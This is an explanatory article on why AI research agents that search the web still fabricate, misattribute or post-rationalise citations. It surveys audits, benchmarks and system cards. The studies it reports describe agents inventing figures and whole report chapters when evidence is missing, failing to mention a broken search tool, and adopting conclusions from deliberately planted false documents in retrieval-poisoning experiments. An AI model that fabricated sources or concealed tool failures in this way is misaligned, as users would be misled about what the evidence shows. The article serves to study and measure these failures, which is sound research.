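# Why AI research agents that can search the web still fabricate sources and claims

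## How a research agent produces a cited report, and what can go wrong

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads web pages over many steps and writes a cited report. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity all offer one, often under the name "deep research". The user types a question and some minutes later receives a long report with links beside its sentences. The agent uses a large language model, a program that learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Ordinary software runs the searches, downloads the pages and passes them to the model.

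The links are there so that readers can check the report, but some lead nowhere and others lead to a real page that doesn't contain the claim. Researchers call these failures hallucinations or fabrications, without implying an intention to deceive. They are more surprising in a research agent than in a chatbot that answers from memory, because the agent could have looked the information up. Examining what text the model had available when it wrote each sentence helps explain how these failures occur.

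### From the question to the finished text

A model can draw only on its context (the text it is currently given) and its parametric knowledge (what it learned in training). Once a page the agent opened earlier drops out of the context, the model can no longer use it, except for what the agent's notes preserve.

Suppose a user asks whether smart water meters make households use less water, and the finished report contains this sentence: "Household water use in Eastmere fell 12 percent in the two years after the town installed smart meters." The sentence links to the annual report of Eastmere's water utility. (The town and the utility are fictional.)

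When the agent plans, its context holds only the question and the developer's standing instructions. The model splits the question into parts and proposes searches for them. It bases these searches on what it learned in training, so an outdated idea of the subject can influence the research before the agent loads any pages.

Next the software sends a query to a search engine and pastes the title, address and few-line snippet of each result into the context. When the search tool is down, the model may write an answer anyway without mentioning the failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this in which, at the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

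The agent then chooses which results to open based on their titles and snippets. How much it leaves out depends on how much it is allowed to search and read. *MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) describes an agent that searches the scientific literature for the magnetic order of materials (how the magnetic moments inside a material line up). Each search returns ten papers, and the agent stops searching after 80 papers. It may read at most 20 of them in full, and only those whose full text is free. Even then, the model receives no more than 8,000 characters per paper, perhaps 1,300 words.

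An agent can also lose text by accident when it opens an ordinary web page. When the software converts the page to plain text, it may miss anything that loads through a script, and a length limit may cut off a useful paragraph that comes after many menus. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at 949 pairs of pages retrieved for the same question, where the answer cited only one page of the pair. They traced 23.6% of the omissions to faults in fetching or parsing. In most of the rest (65.5% of all pairs), the uncited page lacked the information needed to answer the question. A language model made these diagnoses, and human annotators agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 100. The work is aimed at website owners who want more citations, but people reading the report also miss the information on a page that fails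 to load properly.

A long run produces more text than the context can comfortably hold, so many agents carry forward notes instead of the pages themselves. In a multi-agent system, the orchestrator, which assembles the final report, may receive only the other agents' summaries. A note such as "Eastmere: down 12% after meters" leaves out the period the figure covers, and the record of which page it came from may be lost too.

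At the drafting stage, the context holds the question, the notes and whatever pages still fit. The model also has its parametric knowledge, which nobody can switch off. It writes each sentence one fragment of a word at a time, and nothing labels a fragment as coming from a page or from memory. The agent attaches the link last, and some software then checks the citation. In Sun and Peng's agent, if the answer cites a paper that the agent never retrieved, the code sends the answer back to the model once for replacement.

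### What can be wrong with one citation

The link in the Eastmere sentence may point to an annual report that the utility never published. A fabricated source like this is the easiest error to notice because the link doesn't load, though a link to a real page that has moved looks the same to the reader.

Alternatively, the annual report exists but covers pipe repairs and tariffs, with nothing on household water use. The claim is then unsupported, meaning the cited source does not back it, but water use in Eastmere may well have fallen.

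To find out whether the agent had a source for the 12 percent figure, an auditor has to search the other pages it retrieved. If a newspaper article among them gives the figure, the agent misattributed it by linking the wrong page. If no retrieved page gives it, the agent fabricated the claim, even if the figure is true. An outsider often cannot tell which happened, because the product may list only some of the pages the agent read.

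A citation can also be post-rationalised, meaning that the model wrote the claim from memory and attached a source afterwards because it fitted. If the model did this with the 12 percent figure, the annual report would still contain the figure and the link would still work, so a reader who clicked would be satisfied.

This last case requires the distinction between correct and faithful citations that Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) drew in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents before it answers.) A citation is correct if the source supports the claim. It is faithful if, in addition, the source was among the documents in the model's context and had a causal effect on the claim.

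In their example, a model receives a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites the document. It would have given the same answer without the document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put the share of unfaithful citations at roughly one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. The same process can also attach a wrong citation. For example, a model that already has its answer may cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it.

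### Precision and recall

Auditors score a whole report on citation precision and citation recall. Precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Recall is the share of claims needing support that are supported by their citations. If a report has ten such claims, eight of them have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims, precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. An agent can improve its precision by citing less, so readers learn little from either number alone.

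Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTRACE*, an audit of public search and research products, do the counting with two tables of zeros and ones. In the first, $C_{ij}=1$ if statement $i$ cites source $j$. In the second, $S_{ij}=1$ if source $j$ in fact supports statement $i$. What they call citation accuracy is precision:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{ij} C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} C_{ij}},\qquad \text{thoroughness}=\frac{\sum_{ij} C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} S_{ij}}$$

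Thoroughness is like recall but stricter, because it counts every source the report could have cited for a statement, including second and third sources that add nothing. In one worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of them sound, and there are ten statement–source pairs in which the source supports the statement. Accuracy is therefore 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10.

The two tables also distinguish two kinds of error. A statement is misattributed if the source it cites doesn't support it but another listed source does. If a statement's row in $S$ is all zeros, no listed source supports it. Neither table records where the statement came from, so they can't reveal a citation that is correct but unfaithful.

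### Three ways to attach a citation

In the simplest setup, the model writes the citation along with the sentence, while the retrieved pages are in its context. The citation may reflect what the model used, but Wallat and colleagues stress that this isn't guaranteed, since the citation is also generated text.

In a second procedure, the agent first copies passages from its sources, each with its URL, and then writes only from those passages. If the model keeps to them, the source of each claim is known before the claim is written.

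In the third procedure, the model writes the answer first, then a separate step searches for documents that match each sentence and adds them as citations. In one version, the model writes without reading any documents beforehand. In another, it reads retrieved documents, but the citation search ignores which ones it read. Wallat and colleagues call both versions unfaithful by design. The citations can still be correct, which may be enough for a reader who only wants to verify a fact. But the procedure cannot stop the model from writing a claim for which no source exists.

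### How much retrieval helps

Searching greatly reduces the errors. Sun and Peng gave Claude Sonnet 5 the names of 18 materials and asked for their magnetic orders under three conditions, six times each. In the first, the model answered from memory. In the second, it had the abstracts from a single literature search in its context, typically 67 of them. In the third, it ran as the full agent, searching repeatedly and reading full texts. Sun and Peng scored "citation integrity" from 0 to 1 according to whether the cited papers exist, are neither retracted nor from a suspicious publisher, and support the claim.

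The score was 0.425 from memory, 0.812 with one search and 0.867 for the full agent. Most of the gain came with the first search. The 95% interval for the gain from one search to the full agent runs from −0.014 to 0.139, so the extra reading may not have improved the citations, although it did make the answers more accurate and detailed.

The mix of errors also changed. When the model answered from memory, a quarter of the answers that Sun and Peng could check cited only titles that led to no paper. That share fell to 2% with one search and to zero with the full agent. Citations of real papers whose abstracts contradict the claim were harder to eliminate, and checking only that the cited paper exists would not catch them. They made up 17% of the checked citations from memory, 5% with one search, and 7% with the full agent.

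These figures are for one model. When Sun and Peng repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, it scored 0.805 overall from memory and 0.831 as the full agent, a difference within the uncertainty. The overall score combines citations with correctness and detail. A model with a stronger memory gains less from looking things up, at least on well-studied materials.

Commercial products on open questions do worse than the magnetism agent, or did in August 2025, when Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine of them. Of the questions, 168 were contested public issues and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Their headline is a citation accuracy of 40–80% across systems. The results for the research products, with GPT-5's ordinary web search for comparison, were these:

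| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 1.4 |
| You.com, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 0.8 |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 0.3 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 0.2 |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 0.2 |
| You.com, ARI | 39.3% | 62.9% | 1.7 |
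| GPT-5, web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 0.4 |

Perplexity's row shows why citation accuracy alone is misleading. More than half of its citations were accurate, but it gave only one citation for every five statements, and the sources it listed supported almost none of the relevant content in its reports.

The paper reports 40.3% for Gemini in its discussion but 50.3% in its results table, and the table's bottom row falls well outside the headline range. For GPT-5 deep research and You.com's ARI, the shares of relevant statements and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, which would be a coincidence if they were measured separately. The broad finding probably still holds, but the exact 12.5% for the best system is less trustworthy.

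### Developers' own error rates, and how anyone measures them

Developers publish error rates in system cards, the safety and performance documents that accompany a new model. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported at least one major factual error in 5.8% of responses with browsing on and 10.9% with browsing off, so search roughly halved the rate. The error rate per claim was about 0.8%.

Later cards give less direct evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that model's August versions, reports roughly 60% fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of deliberately hard prompts. The web access it mentions is for the grading model, and the absolute rates appear only in a chart. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged as wrong, and cautioned that error rates on such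 conversations are far higher than in everyday use. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's accuracy on closed-book questions, which the model answers without searching. None of these results measures how often citations are unsupported, because a response can be free of factual errors and still link to the wrong pages.

Most citation audits split the report into claims, fetch each cited source, and ask a language model whether the source supports the claim. Every step involves choices, such as whether the Eastmere sentence counts as one claim or three (use fell, it fell by 12 percent, it fell within two years). A wrong percentage would make the whole sentence wrong in the first case and a third of it wrong in the second. In their audit, Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of web addresses that returned an error because of a paywall or a missing page. A statement supported only by a paywalled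 source would therefore count as unsupported.

The model judge is the least reliable part of these evaluations. On 100 checks that people also did by hand, Venkit and colleagues' judge had a correlation of 0.62 with the human labels, which they call moderate. Their default judge was GPT-5, and a GPT-5 product came first in the table. A second judge from another developer would have been reassuring, although the result doesn't prove favouritism. Sun and Peng's judge got 8 of 31 hard cases wrong, most often by accepting a specific claim when the abstract supported only a vaguer one. It also read only abstracts, so it could accept a claim that the full text contradicts. Scores also depend on the judge's instructions. When Sun and Peng's judge was told which material each claim concerned, the correctness score for the single-search condition rose from 0.587 to 0.698 on the same saved answers.

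For these reasons, figures from different studies can't be reliably ranked against each other. Sun and Peng's 0.867 is an average over reported magnetic orders, and a single nonexistent or contradicted paper sets an order's score to zero, even if its other citations are good. The 79.1% for GPT-5 is a share of citations, and it comes from different questions, a different judge and a model one generation older. Comparisons within one study are more reliable because every system gets the same questions, judge and rules for missing pages.

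## Where errors enter a research run: an audit of six agents

Checking the links in a finished report shows which citations are wrong, but not where in the run the agent went wrong. DeepHalluBench, an audit published in January 2026 and later revised, examines the whole run. It covers the research agents of Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Alibaba (Qwen) and xAI (Grok), and an open-source agent from Salesforce.

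### From a run to a list of claims and actions

A research agent plans, searches and summarises in loops, with each summary guiding the next plan. The auditors rebuilt these loops from what each product displays, which may include plans, queries, web addresses and interim summaries. A language model then split the text into claims and actions. In the Eastmere example, "household water use fell 12 percent" is a claim and "search for the utility's annual report" is an action. The model also split the user's question into restrictions, such as "households only". In a sample of 20 runs, the average run contained about 286 claims and 155 actions.

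The software compares each claim with the page it cites. If that page doesn't support the claim, the software searches everything else the agent retrieved to determine whether the claim is misattributed or fabricated. For each comparison, it splits the pages into blocks of 15 sentences and picks the five that best match the claim. A small model, trained to recognise when one text implies another, approves the claim if it finds support with more than 99% confidence. Otherwise a large language model decides. Claims in interim summaries can also pass if they are common knowledge or sensible reflections on earlier, supported claims.

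The revised audit sorts errors into four types. Grounding errors are fabricated or misattributed claims. Noise-induced errors occur when the agent retrieves relevant passages but uses less relevant ones. Intent errors occur when the agent departs from the question, for example by following an irrelevant line of search or by doing nothing to address one of the question's restrictions. In a propagation error, the agent acts on something it made up earlier, for example by searching for the reasons behind a 12 percent fall that no page reported.

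If a run contains $N$ claims, of which $F$ are fabricated and $M$ misattributed, then

$$\text{grounding error}=\frac{F+M}{N}$$

A run with 286 claims, 35 of them fabricated and 25 misattributed, would score 60/286, or 21%.

The noise score takes more work. Software groups the retrieved passages by topic and ranks the groups by relevance. Each group $c$ that the agent ignored incurs a penalty

$$P_c=\frac{S_c\,n_c}{R_c}$$

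where $S_c$ is the number of passages in the group, $n_c$ the number of less relevant groups the agent did use, and $R_c$ the group's rank. Ignoring the top-ranked group of four passages while using ten less relevant groups costs 4 × 10 / 1 = 40. Ignoring a single passage ranked twentieth while using five less relevant groups costs only 0.25. The auditors scale the total against an approximate worst case. A report can score badly here without containing one false sentence, so the score measures neglect more than hallucination.

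The checker agreed with the human labels on 95.2% of claims in FEVER, a standard collection of claims about Wikipedia, and on 87.3% in SciFact-Open, a collection of scientific claims. Two annotators also reviewed 20 complete runs in three rounds, and the auditors rewrote the checker's instructions between rounds. The share of claims and actions with a discrepancy fell from 71% to 46% and then to about 4%. The same 20 runs appear to have been used for both tuning and testing. If so, the final figure makes the checker look better than it is.

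### Error rates on tasks chosen to provoke errors

To find hard cases, the auditors had two other open-source agents attempt 322 candidate questions from three existing benchmarks, and kept the 75 on which those agents made the most errors. In geography and environment, they kept three quarters of the candidates. They then added 25 questions that have no answer. The percentages below therefore don't indicate how often agents make errors on ordinary questions.

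The first version of the audit reported the results in four groups. Its "faulty actions" are actions that are irrelevant, redundant, or based on a fabrication.

| Agent | Fabricated or misattributed claims | Noise score (0 is best) | Faulty actions | Neglected restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 21.7% | 0.28 | 1.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenAI | 22.1% | 0.31 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Perplexity | 22.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.7% |
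| Qwen | 23.1% | 0.24 | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Grok | 27.4% | 0.48 | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 32.3% | 0.10 | 2.9% | 28.8% |

The checker is wrong about 5–13% of the time on the standard collections, so the differences among the first four agents on claims are too small to be meaningful. The noise column also needs caution, because Grok and Perplexity score about 0.33 in the discussion beside the original table, well below their figures in the table. Salesforce's low noise score may only mean that it retrieved a narrower set of pages and had less to neglect.

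Across the six agents, about 10–15% of claims were fabricated and about 7–21% were misattributed. OpenAI and Grok were at the top of the range for fabrication, while Salesforce misattributed more than a fifth of its claims. Salesforce's agent often had a page that supported the claim but linked to a different one. Rechecking the retrieved pages could correct those links, but it wouldn't help with fabricated claims, which none of the pages support.

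However, the total for the two errors is more certain than the split between them, because a misattributed claim looks fabricated when the product doesn't list the page that supports it. This mistake is most likely with Grok, whose interface shows only the report and the addresses of retrieved pages.

Few of each agent's actions were faulty. Most errors arose when the agents turned what they had found into statements or forgot part of the question.

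Other studies have found similar results with different methods. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions with known answers. Seven experts, working from suggestions by language models, marked each stretch of a run that introduced or relied on a mistake affecting the answer. Many of the stretches were spent searching, where the error rate was relatively low. It was much higher when the agent chose between candidate answers or wrote the final one. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of nine models, attributes only 12–14% of errors to retrieval and more than 70% to working out the answer and judging how certain it is.

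### A preference for early and repeated evidence

The auditors cut each run into three equal parts and counted the retrieved passages that the agent used from each. The agents used far fewer passages from the later parts, although they were retrieving more relevant material there. So if an agent finds a press release about Eastmere's 12 percent in its first search and the utility's audited figures in its last, it is more likely to report the press release.

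The auditors call this an anchor effect and suggest that early findings have already filled the context. But an agent may also spend its last loops checking what it has written, so it would need little of the new material. Either explanation would also account for the late peak in the noise score.

Agents also favoured topics that many passages covered. The topic groups Gemini used contained 4.0 passages on average, compared with 2.5 for those it did not use. Topics with more passages may simply be more relevant, so the auditors repeated the comparison within the most relevant quarter of the groups, and then between groups whose relevance scores differed by no more than 0.01. All six agents still favoured larger groups.

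But some of the apparent preference for repetition, perhaps much of it, may come from the counting rule, which treats a group as used if the agent used any one of its passages. An agent that picked 30% of passages at random would use a group of one 30% of the time and a group of four 76% of the time ($1-0.7^4$). Matching the groups on relevance doesn't remove the larger group's advantage.

To test whether the model caused these habits, the auditors ran Salesforce's agent on 20 tasks with GPT-4o and then with GPT-5. The share of used evidence that came from the early part of the run barely changed (38.9% and 39.4%), and neither did the correlation they use to measure the preference for repetition (0.515 and 0.496). They conclude that the habits come from the agent's workflow. The evidence for this is thin because it covers only one agent and two models from one developer. If the counting rule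 produced the patterns, they could also persist after a change of model.

Both habits can lead to unsupported claims when an agent neglects the passage that would have supported or corrected a sentence, though neither directly makes it invent anything. Testing how the amount of searching affects citations would require a separate experiment that varies it.

### How far early errors spread

The auditors emphasize propagation, in which one error triggers others, and compare it to falling dominoes. It appears rare in their data, where only 0.2–1.8% of actions built on content that the agent had fabricated earlier. But in Gemini's and OpenAI's runs, more than 57% of the errors that triggered others occurred in the first third of the run.

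Most triggering errors can occur early in a run even when few actions are affected, because the first percentage is a share of errors and the second is a share of actions. For example, 100 runs of 155 actions each contain 15,500 actions. If 1% of those actions build on a fabrication, 155 are affected and the other 99% are not. If the 155 trace back to 60 original errors, 35 of them in the first third of a run, then 58% of the triggering errors came early.

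The 57% also covers the spread of errors from one claim to another, which the action rate leaves out. The auditors drew a graph linking each error to the one it came from, and it connects fabricated claims to later fabricated claims as well as to actions. For example, an agent can repeat an invented figure of 12 percent in five summaries without taking any misguided action.

Still, the early share exaggerates how dangerous early errors are. Earlier errors have more of the run left in which to trigger others, so more than a third of triggering errors would come early even if each early error did no more harm than a late one. The graph also connects two fabricated claims when a model labels one as implying the other. If the agent drew both from memory, the graph would wrongly show the later claim as a consequence of the earlier one.

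Only three of the six products show enough interim text for this analysis. The third, Salesforce's, had a different pattern, with more than 40% of its errors in the last part of the run.

The human-marked runs support a weaker version of the domino account, in which one error leads to others. Wang and colleagues found that in many failed runs the first error came at the very beginning, but in many others it came at the very end, when few steps remained for it to affect. They also found errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended with the right answer, so a mistake doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. How errors spread between cooperating agents has to be traced separately.

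### Questions without an answer

Half of DeepHalluBench's 100 tasks are short-answer questions, and 25 of those 50 have no correct answer. The auditors made these 25 by changing one detail of an answerable question. For instance, one original question was to name a footballer whose star sign is Taurus and who was the first from his birth country to play in the English Premier League. The auditors changed Taurus to Scorpio, which left nobody who fit. They spent about half an hour on each altered question to confirm that it had no answer.

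The right response is to say so. The published figures give each agent's score on both kinds of question and its overall rate of declining, from which one can work out how often it declined a question that did have an answer:

| Agent | Answerable: correct (of 25) | Answerable: declined (of 25) | Unanswerable: declined (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 13 | 8 |
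| Qwen | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Grok | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The middle column may be off by a question or two, because the auditors ran each question twice and accepted a correct response from either run.

Gemini and Grok almost never declined an unanswerable question. Salesforce's agent declined far more of them, but it declined answerable questions just as often and got none of the answerable ones right. The auditors credit OpenAI and Perplexity with telling the two kinds apart, but Perplexity declined more answerable questions than unanswerable ones. Only OpenAI and Qwen were clearly more likely to decline a question when it was unanswerable, and OpenAI still answered 18 of the 25 unanswerable questions.

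Reluctance to say "I don't know" may not explain all of this. Gemini declined seven questions, all of them answerable, so it could decline but did so on the wrong questions. Recognising that nobody fits a description is also hard, because a failed search looks the same whether the answer doesn't exist or the agent hasn't found it yet. An agent that names the Taurus footballer has found someone who matches every condition but one. That might help a user who misremembered the star sign, provided the agent mentions the mismatch.

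### Filling the gaps in a planned report

In a long report, an agent can leave one part blank and still deliver the rest. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that agents often invent content instead. Its benchmark, FINDER, has 100 tasks, and the paper sorts the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 kinds. Invented content was the most common, at 18.95% of failures. Gathering too little outside information came second, at 16.30%, and the two tended to occur together. These are shares of all failures, so they don't show how many reports or claims were affected.

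An agent running on the model Kimi K2, comparing three famous investors, stated that Duan Yongping's family fund had earned an audited 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. Private investors don't generally publish such figures, so the researchers judged that the agent had probably invented it. Perplexity's agent planned a review of research on corrosion inhibitors with 13 sub-goals and 11 chapters, including statistics from publication databases. When it found that it couldn't access the databases, it kept the plan and wrote the chapters anyway.

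Zhang and colleagues call this "strategic content fabrication", but we can't tell from a report whether the agent had a strategy. Some of the judgements are also questionable. Language models did much of the initial sorting, and in a sample analysis Gemini 2.5 Pro faults an agent for inventing "future events" dated July 2025, although the study appeared in December 2025. The events may still be false, but Gemini judged them so because it assumed the current date was earlier than it was.

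### Pressure to answer as a possible cause

Both sets of findings suggest that agents invent things because the task requires a complete answer. Experts wrote FINDER's tasks by expanding short questions, such as one about how the psychological need for closure affects people's acceptance of misinformation. The expanded version of that question requires at least 6,000 words, at least 30 peer-reviewed references, and sections on methodology and results, even though an agent that has carried out no study has no results to report. Most agents cited less accurately on the expanded tasks than on the short questions, as one would expect if the pressure to give a complete answer were a cause. But the expanded tasks are also harder, which could explain the drop just as well.

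*The Missing "I Don't Know" (2026)*, a position paper, argues that stronger reasoning can help or hurt, depending on whether the system around the model rewards an honest refusal or requires a definite answer. DeepHalluBench cannot test this because it never changes the incentive. It also uses only the text that the products display, so it gives a fabricated claim the same label whether the claim came from the model's training data, a misreading of a page or a guess.

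A more direct test removes the evidence and then changes the information the agent gets about its absence. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took 557 questions and deleted every passage that could answer them from a Wikipedia index. The search tool still returned the closest matches that remained. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer at most 2% of the questions, so the problem did not end with the agents of January 2026. Across all the models tested, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage the tool had returned.

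The researchers then had the tool instead return a short message saying it had found no reliable results. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, the average share of questions they declined to answer rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. These models were able to decline, and much of what they made up was due to the search tool never reporting a failure. A milder warning placed above the irrelevant passages made little difference.

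The message hardly changed Opus 5.5's behavior. It often answered from memory, and was right on about two questions in five. Standing instructions to answer "unknown" when it had no supporting evidence had some effect. It declined 20–21% of the questions under them, but most of the answers it gave still had no supporting evidence.

The clearest hint about the effect of training comes from Search-R1, a small model that was rewarded for matching the correct answer and got nothing for "unknown". It declined fewer than 1% of the questions even when every search returned the message. In 72% of the wrong answers it gave after such messages, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. Never rewarding "unknown" would produce this behaviour, but Search-R1 also differs from the other models in size and base model. Isolating the effect of the reward would require training two copies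 of the same model and rewarding "unknown" in only one.

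## False and low-quality pages as the source of a report's errors

An agent can also report a false claim without inventing anything, because the page it finds may be wrong. For example, if a news site reports that household water use in Eastmere fell 21 percent when it actually fell 12 percent, an agent that copies the figure and correctly cites the article will repeat the error.

A typical citation audit would pass this sentence because the cited page supports it. The citation also counts as correct and faithful, since both terms describe how a claim relates to its source, not whether the source is true. DeepHalluBench would count the claim as supported too, so errors like this are in addition to the ones it found. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* that an answer can agree with its sources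 and still repeat disinformation. An auditor has to check the claim against independent evidence to catch this.

### Planting false documents

Researchers can measure how readily agents accept a false page only if they know in advance which page is false, so Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, built MisKnow-Agent, a program that writes false documents. For each of 100 research tasks, it made up one false conclusion, such as that a chemistry program has a feature that doesn't exist. The researchers confirmed that all 100 conclusions were false by checking them against authoritative records.

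The program then presented each conclusion in many documents. Their supposed publishers ranged from a world-famous institute to a hobbyists' forum, and they were written as research papers, news articles, blog posts or social media posts. The writing was meant to be equally good whoever the publisher was. After filtering, 5,933 documents remained, which the researchers added to the agents' search results but never put on the public web.

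They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. Without a planted document, no report did so. With one planted document, 54.7% did on average. Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research, with these results:

| Planted documents | Open-source agents: reports adopting the false conclusion | Gemini |
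|---|---|---|
| Paper from a high-authority publisher | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper from a medium-authority publisher | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper from a low-authority publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog post, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |
| One paper instead of up to three, high authority | 54.7% | 27% |

For the open-source agents, a document's style mattered more than its publisher's name. Neither adding documents beyond the first nor changing their rank in the search results made much difference.

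The Gemini column is not directly comparable with the others. The researchers couldn't alter Gemini's search results, so they supplied the documents through its interface for user files and left its web search on. Gemini may give more weight to a file that the user appears to have chosen. Even so, it almost always rejected papers from low-authority publishers.

An agent has to retrieve a false document before it can adopt its conclusion. In the six open-source set-ups, the agents retrieved at least one false document in 72–98% of tasks, and adopted the conclusion in 51–81% of the tasks where they had retrieved one. The retrieval rate is artificially high because MisKnow-Agent generated the documents to match the task, and their search snippets stated the conclusion. The adoption rate is a better guide to the real web, although false pages there will seldom answer the user's question so directly.

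Timing had the largest effect. The share of reports that adopted the false documents' conclusion was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search and 85.5% when they appeared in the last search before writing. These documents answered the question outright, which may explain why agents relied on them so heavily when they appeared late. In DeepHalluBench, which counted all relevant passages, agents made little use of evidence they found late. An agent that finds a false document in its last search also has no later search that could turn up contradicting evidence.

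The models could rely on these documents when writing a report even though they had rejected them when asked to check them. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access had each judged it misleading, and those five included all three models that ran the agents.

### What reduced the errors

Without defences, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports. Zhu and colleagues tried two defences. When they instructed DeerFlow to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or several independent sources supported it, the range fell to 37–57%. When a second agent instead checked the finished report claim by claim, the range was 20–58%. Using both defences lowered the rate to 15% in the best case, but with the model Intern-S1-Pro it was still 62%, higher than with either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same collection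 of pages, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

One objection to this experiment is that many of the false conclusions concerned things that don't exist. Real web pages are unlikely to mention that a chemistry program lacks a feature nobody has proposed, so the agents may have had little evidence against the false document.

*DRNOISE* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the contrary evidence available. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent must identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records, including certificate dates and delivery schedules, lead to the same answer, but no single record states it. The researchers added one ordinary-looking article that named the wrong supplier. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%.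 Two other models fell to 1%.

Agents that gave the false answer tended to search less and see fewer of the records. Some had retrieved the records that refuted the article and still gave its answer. Telling the agents to verify their answers helped only partly. The test is harsher than the web in one respect, because the false article is the only document that states an answer directly, while on the web another page often states the true answer just as plainly.

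### False pages without an attacker

False pages exist even when no one is trying to deceive an agent. In 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported that a site called News-USA Today had been quoting EFF staff who did not exist. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published a story on June 9 quoting a fictitious executive director. Its mission statement promises reporting "grounded in verifiable sources". An agent researching digital privacy could copy these quotes accurately, link to the article and pass a citation audit.

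A year before the News-USA Today case, EFF found quotations falsely attributed to it in two other outlets, WinBuzzer and Wander. It also recalled that a reporter at an established local newspaper in Wyoming had filed at least seven stories containing AI-generated quotations from six people.

Research papers now contain made-up material too. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. It looked for each title in large bibliographic databases and Google Scholar. Some real references always fail to match, for instance because of formatting errors, so the study counted only failures above the rate from before chatbots became common. It estimates that papers from 2025 in these four collections contain 146,932 references to works that don't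 exist, a figure extrapolated from data that end in August.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few nonexistent references, so it is hard to avoid these references by excluding obviously bad papers. Journals remove few of them. In 2,241 biology preprints that Zhao and colleagues traced to publication, 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained in the published version.

An agent that copies one of these references will cite a source that never existed. An auditor would probably blame the model for inventing it, although the agent found it in a real paper. Looking up the title may not reveal the error, because Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that exist only as references in other papers.

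The risk per reference is small. On arXiv, the largest of the preprint servers, 0.39% of references in August 2025 were to nonexistent works. An agent that copied 20 references at random from papers there would pick up at least one nonexistent work about 7.5% of the time ($1-0.9961^{20}$). Nobody has measured how often research agents actually pick up such references.

### How many cited pages are poor

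Most measurements of cited pages come from search chatbots, which usually do fewer searches than research agents. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract, an AI-text detector classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because its denominator appears to include pages whose text the researchers couldn't extract.

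The detector made no mistakes on 200 texts by people, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. The true share may therefore be higher than 16%. But an AI-written page can be accurate, and some of the pages the detector flagged were on government sites. The study didn't measure the pages' accuracy.

Content farms, which mass-produce shallow and often ad-filled pages, are a more direct sign of poor quality. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that 4.3% of 8,933 top-ranked search results came from content farms or similar sites. They also asked a small model 1,000 health questions with and without search. Search changed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of them, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. The researchers had chosen obscure questions without settled answers, which are more likely to lead to poor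 pages.

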